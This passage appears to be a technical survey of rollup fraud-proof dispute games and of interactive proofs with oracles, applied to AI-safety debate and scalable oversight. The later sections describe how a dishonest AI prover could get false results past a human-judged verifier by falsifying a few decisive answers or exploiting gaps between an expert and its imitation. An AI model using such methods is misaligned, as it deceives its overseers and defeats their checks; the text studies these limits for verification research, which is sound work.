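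Arbitrum's earlier protocol settled disputes one pair at a time, which allowed delay attacks. At a week per dispute, an attacker with 20 identities could stop withdrawals for 20 weeks by forfeiting 20 bonds in a row. According to *AIP*, the governance proposal for BoLD, this danger is why Arbitrum allowed only approved validators. BoLD pits the correct assertion against all its rivals at once, so extra attackers don't lengthen the dispute.

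An attacker can still cause one delay, so the bond must be large enough to make that expensive. The bridge contract held about \$3.4 billion in October 2024. Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes* (2024) estimates that a week's delay would cost the bridge's users \$3.27 million at 5% interest a year, and recommends a bond above \$3.7 million.

An attacker could also beat an honest challenger through censorship, by bribing the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the challenger's moves until its time runs out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) models this attack with BoLD's parameters. The honest side needs around 60 transactions, and the challenge period is about 50,000 blocks, or a week. Around 2% of block proposers use default software to choose transactions. To keep a move out of one of their blocks, an attacker would have to outbid it for all the block's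 space, which could hold about 60 such moves. A week isn't obviously too long for a few dozen moves, because the potential prize was around \$10 billion when the paper appeared.

The honest side also needs enough money to post its bonds before it can win them back. Suppose 20 false assertions each diverge from the correct one at a different block. The attackers have locked up 72,000 ETH, and the honest side needs 14,700 ETH: 3,600 for its own assertion and 555 to open the next level at each of the 20 blocks. Each further false assertion costs the attackers about 6.5 times what it forces the honest side to add. This ratio favors the defense, but an attacker with enough capital could still exhaust the honest side's funds. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could steal funds this way, and the Arbitrum Foundation's guarantee requires an honest participant who still has resources. Arbitrum's contracts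 therefore let strangers pool money behind an assertion, after each has checked it on their own computer.

### How Optimism and Cartesi handle many attackers

Optimism's rollup, OP Mainnet, uses a separate dispute game for each proposed result. Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* gives the default settings for new chains that use its OP Stack software, though each chain can change them. The top 30 levels of the game narrow the disagreement to one block, and the remaining 43 narrow it to one MIPS instruction, which a contract executes. MIPS is an older processor design that is simple to emulate. Each side has 3.5 days on a chess clock. A player who is about to run out of time gets at least three hours to answer, and this minimum rises to 27 hours just before the final step.

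Every move requires a bond, starting at 0.08 ETH and rising by about 9.5% per level to 60 ETH at the deepest level. Narrowing the dispute to a single block takes about 13 ETH in bonds from both sides together, while a complete game takes 691 ETH. In a complete game, the side that challenges a false proposal posts about 361 ETH and its opponent posts 330 ETH. An honest challenger facing ten such games at once would need about 3,600 ETH, slightly more than the attackers.

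Optimism pays the bond behind each refuted claim to whoever refuted it, so an honest defender would win the attackers' bonds at the end. However, the *Fault Dispute Game* specification for Base, a rollup that the exchange Coinbase built on the same software, describes moves that send bonds to the wrong party even though the verdict is correct. An audit by Spearbit (2024) found that an honest defender with limited funds could lose all its ETH by playing the wrong strategy.

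Cartesi, another rollup project, runs disputes as knockout tournaments. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the contract pairs up conflicting claims, eliminates one of each pair, and pairs the survivors again. Everyone with the correct result backs the same claim, so against 1,023 false claims the honest side plays only ten matches. Its effort grows with the logarithm of the number of attackers. The delay also grows with the number of rounds. If stalling stretches each round to a week, ten rounds take ten weeks. Cartesi's later algorithm, *Dave* (2024), is designed to finish in two to five challenge periods. Both the delay and the honest side's cost grow logarithmically with what the attackers spend, so bonds can then be small enough for individuals to pay.

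| Protocol | Delay with many attackers | Honest side's capital |
|---|---|---|
| BoLD | at most about 12.7 days | grows in proportion to the attackers', at about 1 to 6.5 |
| Optimism | about 7 days of clock time, plus extensions | grows in proportion, at about 1.1 to 1 for challenging false proposals |
| Cartesi, tournaments | grows with the logarithm of the number of claims | grows the same way |
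| Cartesi, Dave | about 2 to 5 challenge periods | grows with the logarithm of the attackers' losses |

The figures for BoLD and Optimism count only bonds, not transaction fees. They also omit waiting periods after a verdict, which by default add 3.5 days on Optimism before a result is final.

In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the honest side uses its rewards from each round of disputes to fund its bonds for the next, so it can fight about twice as many opponents each time. It can defeat 1,000 opponents in about ten rounds without adding to its initial capital.

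### What has happened since launch

For its first years, Optimism had a seven-day window but no fraud proofs. Blockworks' *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia* reports that the window instead gave two committees time to upgrade the system if they noticed fraud. On June 10, 2024, Optimism opened proposals and challenges on OP Mainnet to anyone. It kept safeguards, which it called "training wheels", because confidence in such complex code would take time (Optimism, 2024). According to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*, a Security Council could limit participation to approved parties again if the proof system failed. Optimism used this fallback two months later, after audits found serious flaws, and reopened the system in September 2024.

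Arbitrum activated BoLD on February 12, 2025. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, Arbitrum One is the only DAO-owned chain that lets anyone validate. Many smaller rollups restrict who can validate. Optimism's deployment tool starts new chains with a version of the dispute game that is open only to one named proposer and one named challenger. On one chain that L2BEAT lists, only the sole proposer can submit fraud proofs, so no outsider can contest its results.

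Most of the faults that have come to light concern the referee. If the contract and the honest side's software differ on even one instruction, an honest participant can follow every rule and lose the last step. Developers and auditors have repeatedly found differences of this kind:

- In August 2023, before BoLD's launch, Trail of Bits' *Offchain Arbitrum Challenge v2* (2023) identified 34 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several were in the code that builds and checks the Merkle commitments.
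- In October 2025, a transaction on a test network revealed that Arbitrum's ordinary software and its proving machine allowed different stack depths for programs written with Stylus, a feature that runs WASM programs. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) records that the council upgraded both live networks about two hours after learning of it.
- In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Arbitrum Nitro External DA* (2026) reported that the contract's check of certain outside data behaved differently from the reference machine.
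- Release notes from Optimism in 2026 describe an error in kona, a program that computes the correct result for disputes. Under heavy load, it gave a fee a value above 1 where the rollup itself always used 1.

Arbitrum's Security Council has since added a guard to BoLD against undiscovered faults. Anyone can trigger it if the referee accepts two contradictory answers to the same step. Settlement then stops, and unconfirmed withdrawals wait until it resumes. Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action* reports that the council also paused new Stylus programs in the same action, at the start of October 2026, because attacks on them were becoming more sophisticated, partly through AI tools. The Arbitrum Foundation said it had found no way to steal users' funds.

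Nine of the council's twelve members can immediately replace any of Arbitrum's main contracts, not just the referee. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council used this power in April 2026 to freeze about 30,766 ETH held by someone who had stolen from another project, KelpDAO. The council temporarily replaced a contract on Ethereum, moved the money and restored the original. No fraud proof could have done this, because the rollup had executed the transactions correctly. L2BEAT rates Arbitrum One at Stage 1, the middle of its three levels of independence from such control. Bankless notes that Arbitrum can't reach the highest level while the council can change outcomes when there is no bug.

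There appears to be no public count of how many disputes have occurred on the live networks or how far they went. The interactive replay in Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* uses events from Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no value. Few disputes could mean that the prospect of losing thousands of ETH deters attackers, but it could also mean that nobody has seriously tried to steal funds. Because a council can step in, even a long period without theft is weak evidence of how well the dispute game would work alone.

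An absence of disputes also doesn't show that anyone was checking. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) observes that when cheating looks unlikely, it is cheapest to assume that someone else has verified the results. Validators earn rewards for successful challenges, but one that reruns every transaction for years without finding a false result earns none. Optimism's *Bond Incentives* assumes that bond rewards cover the cost of running a challenger and tying up capital, and provides no separate payment.

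The deployments therefore show that a contract acting as referee can execute one step of a very long computation, and that keeping this contract identical to the program it checks takes continual work. They provide little basis for estimating how often an honest challenger with enough money would notice a well-prepared attack and answer it in time.

### From fraud proofs to validity proofs

Validity proofs remove the need for a watchful challenger. The rollup posts a short cryptographic argument that its result is correct, and Ethereum verifies the argument before accepting the result. Users no longer wait a week for possible objections before their withdrawals complete. Validity proofs have become cheap enough to generate that the main optimistic rollups are adopting them, in different ways.

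Optimism (2026) announced in February that validity proofs would become the standard on the OP Stack, starting with OP Mainnet, with instant withdrawals as the eventual goal. Its partner is Succinct, which builds provers. Succinct also offers a hybrid design, in which a rollup remains optimistic but settles any dispute with one cryptographic proof. Succinct's *Fault Proof Architecture* describes this design, which replaces the chess clocks with a deadline and has no bisection, so the challenger doesn't have to pay for dozens of moves. The rollup Celo has used a version of this system.

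Base combines the two approaches in a system called Azul. Base's *Proof Contracts* specifies that the contracts verify a proof when someone posts a result and can accept a second proof of the same result. Anyone who finds an invalid proof can still have it challenged or cancelled during a waiting period. This protects against errors in the proof software, such as the Fiat-Shamir mistakes described earlier.

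Arbitrum intends to keep its fraud proofs. In August 2026, Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours* reported that Offchain Labs was working on adding validity proofs to BoLD as a faster route to confirmation, which would cut withdrawal times from about a week to a few hours. The change was not yet live and needed a DAO vote.

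## Why algebraic proofs fail when the computation consults an oracle

A smart contract can settle the last step of a rollup dispute because it can execute that step itself. All the protocols so far need the computation written out in full, as a program or a circuit. But some tasks depend on answers that no program supplies. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that drafts a long legal contract, and a person judges whether each passage is correct. A client can write down the plan "ask an expert about every passage and accept if all are correct", but not how the expert decides.

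### Oracle computations and relativization

Complexity theorists model the expert as an oracle, a function $O$ from bit strings to bits. A program can query the oracle and receive the answer in one step, but it has no access to the oracle's internal workings. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats the program as a plan in ordinary language and each oracle query as a question to a human judge. A useful proof must then reduce both the number of questions the verifier asks and its computing time.

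A theorem relativizes if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation all have access to the same oracle, whatever function that oracle computes. The easier half of IP = PSPACE, that IP is contained in PSPACE, relativizes because a machine that searches all possible conversations can query the oracle whenever the verifier would. The other half, that PSPACE is contained in IP, needs sum-check and does not relativize.

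In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no relativizing proof can settle that question. Fortnow observed in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that over the nearly two decades that followed, every result in complexity theory relativized except some on interactive proofs.

### The step that fails

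Suppose a prover claims to know how many of the $2^{20}$ 20-bit queries an oracle $O$ answers with 1. The parties have no formula for $O$ that they could turn into a polynomial, so they use its multilinear extension $\tilde O$. Sum-check runs normally for twenty rounds, but the verifier then needs the value of $\tilde O$ at a random point, whose coordinates are numbers such as 5 or 31. The oracle accepts only bit strings, so the verifier can't query it for this value.

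An oracle with two-bit questions shows what the verifier is missing. At the point (2, 3),

$$\tilde O(2,3) = 2\,O(00) - 3\,O(01) - 4\,O(10) + 6\,O(11).$$

No coefficient is zero, so the verifier needs all four answers. In general, a coefficient can be zero only if some coordinate of the point is 0 or 1, which almost never happens in a large field. The value for the 20-bit oracle therefore depends on all 1,048,576 answers, and a verifier that collected them could do the count without a prover.

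Having the prover supply $\tilde O(r)$ doesn't help either, because the verifier would still need to check it. The parties could run another sum-check, since $\tilde O(r)$ is a sum over all bit strings, but that would end with the verifier needing $\tilde O$ at another random point.

The GKR protocol fails in the same way. Its verifier works with field elements instead of the bits or numbers that the gates receive. In the earlier example these were 48 and 76, the values of $V_1$ at two random points. The verifier can add or multiply 48 and 76, but it can't query an oracle on (48, 76) when the oracle takes two bits.

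The parties can move the oracle out of the circuit by listing its answers as extra input. The GKR protocol then checks the rest of the computation, but in its last step the verifier evaluates the extension of the whole input, which again depends on every answer. In the contract example, the client would save computing time, but the expert would still have to read every passage.

### One wrong answer in a million

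For some computations, no protocol can avoid this. Suppose the result is the parity of an oracle's answers to 1,000,000 fixed questions, the answers are random, and the verifier asks the oracle 1,000 questions. A cheating prover can reverse the answer to one of the million questions, chosen at random, and otherwise behave as the honest prover would if the reversed answer were real, so that it claims the wrong parity.

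Until the verifier asks about the altered answer, the conversation is identical to an honest one with a slightly different oracle, so the verifier can't tell which answer is false. It asks about at most one answer in a thousand, so it catches the prover with probability at most 0.1%.

More rounds or longer messages don't help, because the argument depends only on the number of questions to the oracle. To catch this prover half the time, the verifier has to ask at least 500,000 questions. But a single true value of the oracle's extension at a random point would almost always expose the lie.

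Parity is an extreme case, but ordinary decisions can be just as fragile. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the prover says that exactly 50 do, one misjudged paper overturns the result, so the verifier has to check all 50. If the prover says that 66 do, the result can be wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 don't, and checking ten of them at random would find at least one unsupportive paper about 95% of the time.

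### Oracles that separate IP from PSPACE

Theorists found this kind of limit before they had sum-check. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed an oracle for which some problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, has no interactive proof. With an oracle, one such problem is whether the oracle answers 0 to every 100-bit question. A single counterexample proves that it doesn't. But if there is only one, a prover can deny that it exists, and a verifier that asks the oracle a million random questions finds it with probability below one in $10^{24}$.

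The two then conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. The protocol of Lund and colleagues disproved this in 1989. The earlier oracle result was correct, but it rules out only proofs of the theorem that would work for every oracle. It also doesn't determine what happens with other oracles. If the oracle can solve every problem in PSPACE, for instance, IP and PSPACE are still equal.

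*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 for a random oracle, so the separation does not require a specially built one. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers 1 to an odd number of $n$-bit questions. A machine can go through all $2^n$ questions while remembering only its place and the current parity, so the problem is in PSPACE. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny fraction of these questions.

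For every large enough length $n$, any given verifier gives the right answer for at most two thirds of all oracles. The fraction of oracles for which it is right at many widely spaced lengths shrinks as more lengths are added, and is below one in $10^{17}$ for 100 lengths. So with probability 1 over the choice of oracle, no verifier succeeds at every length.

Chang and colleagues proved the same for a problem in coNP. With a random oracle, the claim that the oracle never answers 1 is almost always false, so they grouped the questions into blocks and asked whether any block gets only 1s. They chose the block size so that about 37% of oracles have no such block and about 37% have exactly one. Their results extend to proofs with several provers who cannot communicate. Without an oracle, such proofs exist for exactly the problems in NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponentially long proofs.

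These results refuted Charles Bennett and John Gill's hypothesis that if a relationship between complexity classes holds relative to almost all oracles, it also holds without an oracle.

The separation depends on a clear gap between the verifier's acceptance probabilities on true and false claims. Chang and colleagues define a class called IPP, in which the verifier must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, but the margins can be arbitrarily small. IPP equals PSPACE for every oracle. To prove a claim about a PSPACE computation, the prover states the configuration at the halfway point, and the verifier picks one half at random. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, which the verifier checks itself, querying the oracle if necessary.

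If the claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false at every stage, so for a billion-step run the verifier finds an error with probability at least about one in a billion. Refereed delegation uses the same search, but the referee uses the second server's answers to find a false half.

Every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently is in PSPACE and so has an interactive proof. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether such problems still have interactive proofs relative to every oracle.

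### Why computational soundness does not help

The oracle separations between IP and PSPACE assume that a cheating prover has unlimited computing power, so they do not rule out arguments. Kilian's and Micali's arguments start from a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), so theorists studied PCPs next. Fortnow constructed an oracle with which, for every fixed $k$, some problem in NP has no PCP that a verifier can check by reading about $n^k$ positions. Without an oracle, reading a constant number of positions is enough for every problem in NP.

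*On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) proves impossibility results for several natural oracles, including random ones. In *On Valiant's Conjecture*, Hall-Andersen and Nielsen explain informally that not every statement about a computation with an oracle can have a PCP whose verifier need not check every oracle query, though particular statements may.

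Many theorists concluded that succinct arguments must fail too. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, point out that this does not follow, because succinct arguments exist for some oracles that rule out useful PCPs. They proved directly that random oracles rule out both. For computations of $t$ steps that query a random oracle, they show two limits:

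- Some deterministic computations have no argument whose verifier makes far fewer than $t$ queries. The verifier could repeat the whole computation with $t$ queries.
- Some computations with a witness have no argument much shorter than $t$ bits. The prover could send the whole witness in $t$ bits.

In the example for the second limit, a $t$-bit string $w$ is a witness if the oracle's answers to $t$ questions all begin with 0. Each question is $w$ followed by one of the numbers from 1 to $t$. An argument much shorter than $w$ cannot specify $w$, so the verifier cannot determine which questions to ask.

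Both limits hold even against cheating provers with bounded computing time and a bounded number of queries, and similar limits hold for interactive arguments. The parity example shows why bounding computing time doesn't help. The cheating prover does the same work as the honest one, with one answer reversed. Cryptography protects a verifier by making successful lies hard to compute, so it doesn't help when lying takes no more work than proving honestly.

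The theorem does not affect Micali's argument for ordinary computations, in which only the parties query the random oracle. Its limits apply to arguments that prove an earlier argument passes verification, which some blockchain systems use to extend a proof as a computation continues. Checking the earlier argument requires hashing, so the new statement is about a computation that queries the oracle. Developers avoid the problem by writing a real hash function into the circuit, but the random-oracle security proof no longer covers that step.

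No one yet knows whether such step-by-step proofs can be built from a random oracle in some other way. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen rule this out for zero-knowledge proofs that take in a long witness piece by piece.

The theorem also does not rule out proofs for computations whose result does not depend on every oracle answer being correct. Chen, Kalai and Xi build single-prover proofs for some of these computations, and the next section covers those proofs.

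### Algebrization

*Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) identified the extra access that algebraic proofs need. A result about such proofs algebrizes if it holds when the computation can query an oracle $O$ and the verifier can also query a low-degree extension of $O$. The verifier can then get the value it needs at the end of sum-check with a single query to the extension. The paper showed that IP = PSPACE algebrizes, as does the theorem that several provers can prove everything in NEXP.

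Fortnow had already built oracles that contain their own extensions and shown that IP equals PSPACE relative to them. In his version, the computation and the verifier query the same oracle.

With the 20-bit oracle, a single query to the extension returns a number that depends on more than a million ordinary answers. The theorem gives no way to obtain that number from an oracle that answers one question at a time.

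Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, object that the definition of algebrization does not apply to most types of statements, and that two results that algebrize might together imply one that doesn't. *An axiomatic approach to algebrization* replaces the definition with an axiom about low-degree polynomials that can be checked efficiently. The axiom is enough to prove IP = PSPACE, but not MIP = NEXP, the corresponding theorem for several provers.

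### Oracles that allow succinct arguments

Barbara and colleagues list three types of structured oracle for which cryptographers have built succinct arguments:

- A signed random oracle signs its answers, so the prover can pass them on and the verifier can check the signatures.
- A low-degree random oracle is a random polynomial of low degree that answers questions at any point of the field.
- An arithmetized random oracle comes with a polynomial encoding of its behavior.

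In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner give the construction for low-degree oracles. It applies the idea of Williams's batch evaluation to the oracle's polynomial, so the verifier can check all the answers with one query at a random point. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, this method gives short one-message arguments for every NP computation that queries the oracle.

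Barbara and colleagues describe all three types as hard to build in practice. A trusted party or a tamper-proof device could act as a low-degree oracle. One could also turn an ordinary hash function into a polynomial, but a hash circuit of depth $D$ would give a polynomial of degree about $2^D$. Strong hash functions in wide use have depths from 25 to about 3,000, so the degree would be at least 33 million, and the size of the statement to prove grows in proportion to the degree.

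These oracles are also poor models of a human expert. An expert could sign answers but would still have to give every one, so signatures would not save the expert time. An expert also has no meaningful answer to a question whose first "bit" is 31.

### The relativization heuristic

Because of this difficulty, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute proposes as a rule of thumb that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team reasons that people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person out as a Boolean circuit or extend a person's answers to points of a finite field. Even if an oracle gave answers at such points, they would be very unlikely to fit a low-degree polynomial. According to Li and colleagues, all theoretical work on debate before theirs also treats human judgment as a black-box oracle.

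The team attaches several qualifications:

- It has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. Someone may find a useful exception, which the team would welcome because non-relativizing methods are often stronger.
- The rule applies to messy settings in which the verifier is a human or something similar. Other methods may work when a stronger verifier is available, such as one that can check a formal proof of a model's answer.
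- Relativizing is necessary but not sufficient. Giving both parties the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition, but not those of the AI system's own intuition, which would need a second oracle.

The heuristic is most convincing for protocols meant to work with any judge and any task, because the impossibility theorems apply directly to them. It is weaker for a particular human judge, because people usually give similar answers to similar questions, so a model can learn to predict many of their answers.

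Barbara and colleagues note that if an oracle is easy to predict, the parties can learn it and then use an ordinary argument. If the oracle is a human expert, the client could train a neural network to imitate the expert, and the server could prove that it ran this network correctly. The proof would guarantee only that the result follows from the network's answers, so a dishonest server could still look for questions on which the network and the expert disagree.

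## Single-prover proofs for two kinds of oracle computation

A client whose plan depends on an expert's answers could use two provers and let each expose the other's false claims, as in AI safety debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that this assumes two equally capable AI models, both with an incentive to debate properly, and one of them truthful. When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they noted that truthfulness depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold for every task.

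Chen and colleagues therefore use one prover and make an assumption about the computation or the oracle instead. Some assumption is unavoidable, because Barbara and colleagues showed that no succinct argument works for every computation that queries a random oracle.

### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

Suppose a computation asks an oracle $\ell$ questions. It is $\varepsilon$-robust if, for every input of a given length, changing up to $\varepsilon\ell$ of the answers leaves the result the same. For example, if 600,000 of a million answers are in favor, changing fewer than 100,000 of them cannot overturn a majority vote. Changing a single answer always flips the parity, though, and it can also overturn the narrowest majority. A computation that takes majorities is therefore robust only if close votes never occur.

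The definition is harder to state when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose an expert first decides which of two checklists applies to a contract, then answers the 999 questions on that checklist. If the prover falsifies the first answer, its record of questions and answers may differ from the true record in all 1,000 places, even though the expert would agree with the other 999 answers.

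Chen and colleagues therefore count only the false answers. Their definition divides the questions into levels, where each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. An adversary changes some first-level answers, gets the oracle's true answers to the questions these lead to, changes some of those answers, and continues to the last level. The computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same for every record the adversary can produce with at most $\varepsilon\ell$ changes in total. The checklist computation can tolerate one false answer only if both checklists would lead to the same verdict.

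### A proximity proof over the questions and answers

As the previous section explained, the parties can use the GKR protocol if the oracle's answers are listed as extra input, but the verifier then needs the whole list. Robustness removes this requirement. It means that if the claim is false, the true list differs in more than an $\varepsilon$-fraction of places from every list that would make the computation accept. The verifier can then use an interactive proof of proximity, which detects the false claim by reading only a few places in the list.

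The verifier has no copy of the record, so the prover has to supply those places. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and writes down every question and answer. The parties run a proximity proof that the rest of the computation accepts when it takes this record as input. The proof ends with a set of places to read, about $1/\varepsilon$ of them, and a test on their contents.
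2. The prover sends the questions and answers at those places. The verifier applies the test and asks the oracle each question to check the answer.
3. The parties run the GKR protocol to prove that the computation really asks those questions on this input. Without this step, the prover could substitute other questions whose true answers happen to pass the test.

The second and third steps force the prover to send the contents of the true record, so the proximity proof is as sound as if the verifier had read that record. The polynomials encode only the record and the parts of the computation between oracle calls, so the verifier never needs the oracle's value at a field point.

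### Fixing the record level by level

With two levels of oracle questions, the GKR protocol cannot check the second-level questions, because they depend on the oracle's first-level answers. The obvious replacement is another proximity proof, which shows that the second-level questions follow from the first-level record.

This is not enough, because a second-level question may depend on a single first-level answer even when the final result does not. The second proof shows only that some record close to the true first level leads to the questions the prover sent. Several close records may lead to different questions, and the prover could choose among them after learning which places the verifier will read.

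Chen and colleagues prevent this with checksums. The prover first sends a checksum of every level, and each proximity proof also shows that the record matches these checksums. At most one record close to the true first level can match, and that record determines the second-level questions. The oracle determines the answers to those questions, and the second checksum then allows at most one record close to the result. The same holds for every further level. The prover can still include some false answers, but the proximity proofs keep their total within $\varepsilon\ell$, and that many false answers do not change the result.

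For $d$ levels, the parties run $d$ proximity proofs and then the GKR protocol for the first-level questions, which depend only on the input. The verifier asks the oracle roughly $d/\varepsilon$ questions. If every question depends on the one before, then $d=\ell$, and the verifier asks more questions than the original computation does.

### A commitment and random openings

The third protocol is an argument whose complexity does not grow with the number of levels. The prover builds a Merkle tree over its record and sends the root. It then uses Kilian's argument to prove that the committed record is consistent, meaning that, given the recorded answers, the computation makes exactly the recorded queries and accepts. This statement doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers are part of the prover's record. A prover that can convince the verifier must know such a record, since an algorithm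 that reruns the prover could extract it.

The record may still contain false answers. The verifier therefore picks random places, asks the prover to open them, and puts those questions to the oracle. If more than 1% of the answers are false, one check misses the false ones with probability below 0.99, and 690 checks all miss them with probability at most

$$0.99^{690} \approx 0.00097,$$

which is less than one in 1,000. If at most 1% are false and the computation is 1%-robust, they cannot have changed the result. Chen and colleagues use $2/\varepsilon$ checks, or 200 in this case, which miss too many false answers at most 13.5% of the time. They state the overall soundness error as 1/2, and repetition lowers it.

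The number of checks does not depend on the length of the record. At a minute per question, an expert would need over eight working years to answer a million questions, but less than twelve hours to answer 690.

### What the protocols cost

Chen and colleagues prove four theorems. In the table, $D$ is the circuit's depth, $n$ is the input length, and $2^{-\sigma}$ is the soundness error of the two proofs. The bounds omit logarithmic factors, except in the number of rounds in the last row. They also omit factors for the length of a question and the cryptographic keys.

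| Setting | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level | $\sigma(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $D$ | any prover |
| Robust, $d$ levels | $\sigma d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ | any prover |
| Robust, any number of levels | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | $2/\varepsilon$ | constant | polynomial-time provers |
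| Low-degree oracle | $n$ | 1 | $\log n$ | polynomial-time provers |

The verifier's time in the first two rows includes $\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{\ell D}$, where it is $2\sqrt{\ell D}$. For a million questions and a depth of 100, the minimum is 20,000 steps, at $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$.

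A 1%-robust computation is also 0.01%-robust, so the client can choose either setting. Ignoring $\sigma$ and the time to read the input, the verifier asks about 100 questions and takes a million steps at 1%, while at 0.01% it asks 10,000 questions and takes 20,000 steps. A client would probably choose 1% if a person answers the questions and a computer does the rest.

The proximity proof comes from *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead* (Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020). The 2020 version contained an error, which Rothblum and Rothblum corrected in June 2026 by adjusting the protocol. A better proximity proof is unlikely to lower the square-root limit by much because, under a cryptographic assumption, some shallow computations allow no substantially better trade-off between the number of places the verifier reads and the amount of communication.

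### One question to a low-degree oracle

The fourth protocol assumes that the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial $O$ over a finite field, and that the parties can query $O$ at any point of the field. Under these assumptions, the computation does not need to be robust, so the protocol can verify even a parity.

The prover constructs a polynomial $G$ such that $G(i)$ is the $i$-th question, and a polynomial $F(z) = O(G(z))$, so $F(i)$ is the $i$-th answer. It commits to both with a polynomial commitment, a cryptographic scheme that lets it later prove a committed polynomial's value at any point. The prover uses Kilian's argument to show that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then draws a random $u$, the prover opens $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and the verifier queries the oracle once, at $G(u)$, to check $F(u)$.

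For example, let $O(z) = z^2$ over the field with 97 elements, and let the questions be 3, 5 and 7. Then $G(z) = 2z+1$ takes these values at $z = 1, 2, 3$, and $F(z) = 4z^2+4z+1$ gives the answers 9, 25 and 49. A prover that claims 26 as the second answer could commit to $3z^2+8z-2$, which equals 9, 26 and 49 at the same positions. If the verifier draws $u=10$, the prover opens $G(10)=21$ and the false polynomial's value, 87, but the oracle's answer to 21 is 53. The false polynomial agrees with $F$ only at 1 and 3, so the verifier accepts the false answer with probability 2/97.

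This is Williams's batch evaluation with an oracle in place of the circuit. If the computation has $S$ gates and $O$ has degree $k$, a false $F$ agrees with $O(G(z))$ on at most $Sk$ points. The field has at least $2^\lambda$ elements, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter, so the verifier almost never draws one of those points. To construct $F$, the prover may have to make up to $Sk$ oracle queries, many of them at points the original computation never uses. The polynomial commitment relies on the hardness of a lattice problem.

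### Whether chains of human judgments are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when people supply the answers. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right would mean little. This is a good reason to design robust procedures, but many existing tasks are not robust.

One such task is the earlier example of checking that every passage of a contract is correct. If one passage out of 10,000 is harmful and the prover reports it as fine, the client has only about a 7% chance of finding it with 690 random checks. These checks can establish that at most 1% of the passages are bad, but the client could learn that by sampling passages without a prover. The protocol is more useful when a long computation turns the answers into new questions or a final result. But if that computation is a chain of reasoning in which every step must hold, one wrong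 step can invalidate the result, and random checks will probably miss it, as in the contract example.

The verifier also cannot tell from the conversation that a computation isn't robust. If it isn't, a prover can probably get a false result accepted by falsifying a few decisive answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a debate protocol with a similar requirement, called stability. That protocol gives no answer when stability fails, so the failure makes it less useful but does not lead to false outputs.

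Chen and colleagues suggest creating robustness through redundancy, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Repeating each question does not help against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose a verdict needs all of 1,000 judgments to be right, and the client collects five answers for each. To reverse one judgment, the prover has to change three answers instead of one, but the record now has 5,000 answers, so the fraction it must change falls from 0.1% to 0.06%. With $2/\varepsilon$ checks, the verifier would ask over 3,000 questions, more than the 1,000 it would ask if it made every judgment itself without repetition.

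Repeating whole lines of reasoning works better. If a client takes the majority verdict of 1,001 separate ten-step arguments that all reach the same conclusion, a prover has to falsify at least one step in each of 501 arguments to change the verdict, or about 5% of all the answers. But few real questions are likely to have that many separate short arguments.

Redundancy also does little to correct mistakes that people share. These protocols define the correct result as the one the expert's answers lead to, so random checks cannot reveal an error that the expert also makes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors, and a majority of people with the same bias would repeat them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers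 are least likely to catch.

Human answers also vary, but the protocols treat the oracle as a fixed function. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, models a person's answer as partly random. If an expert answers differently 1% of the time when asked again, an honest prover would pass all 690 checks only about once in 1,000 runs. The verifier would have to allow some mismatches, and the computation would have to be robust to a larger fraction of false answers than this inconsistency produces.

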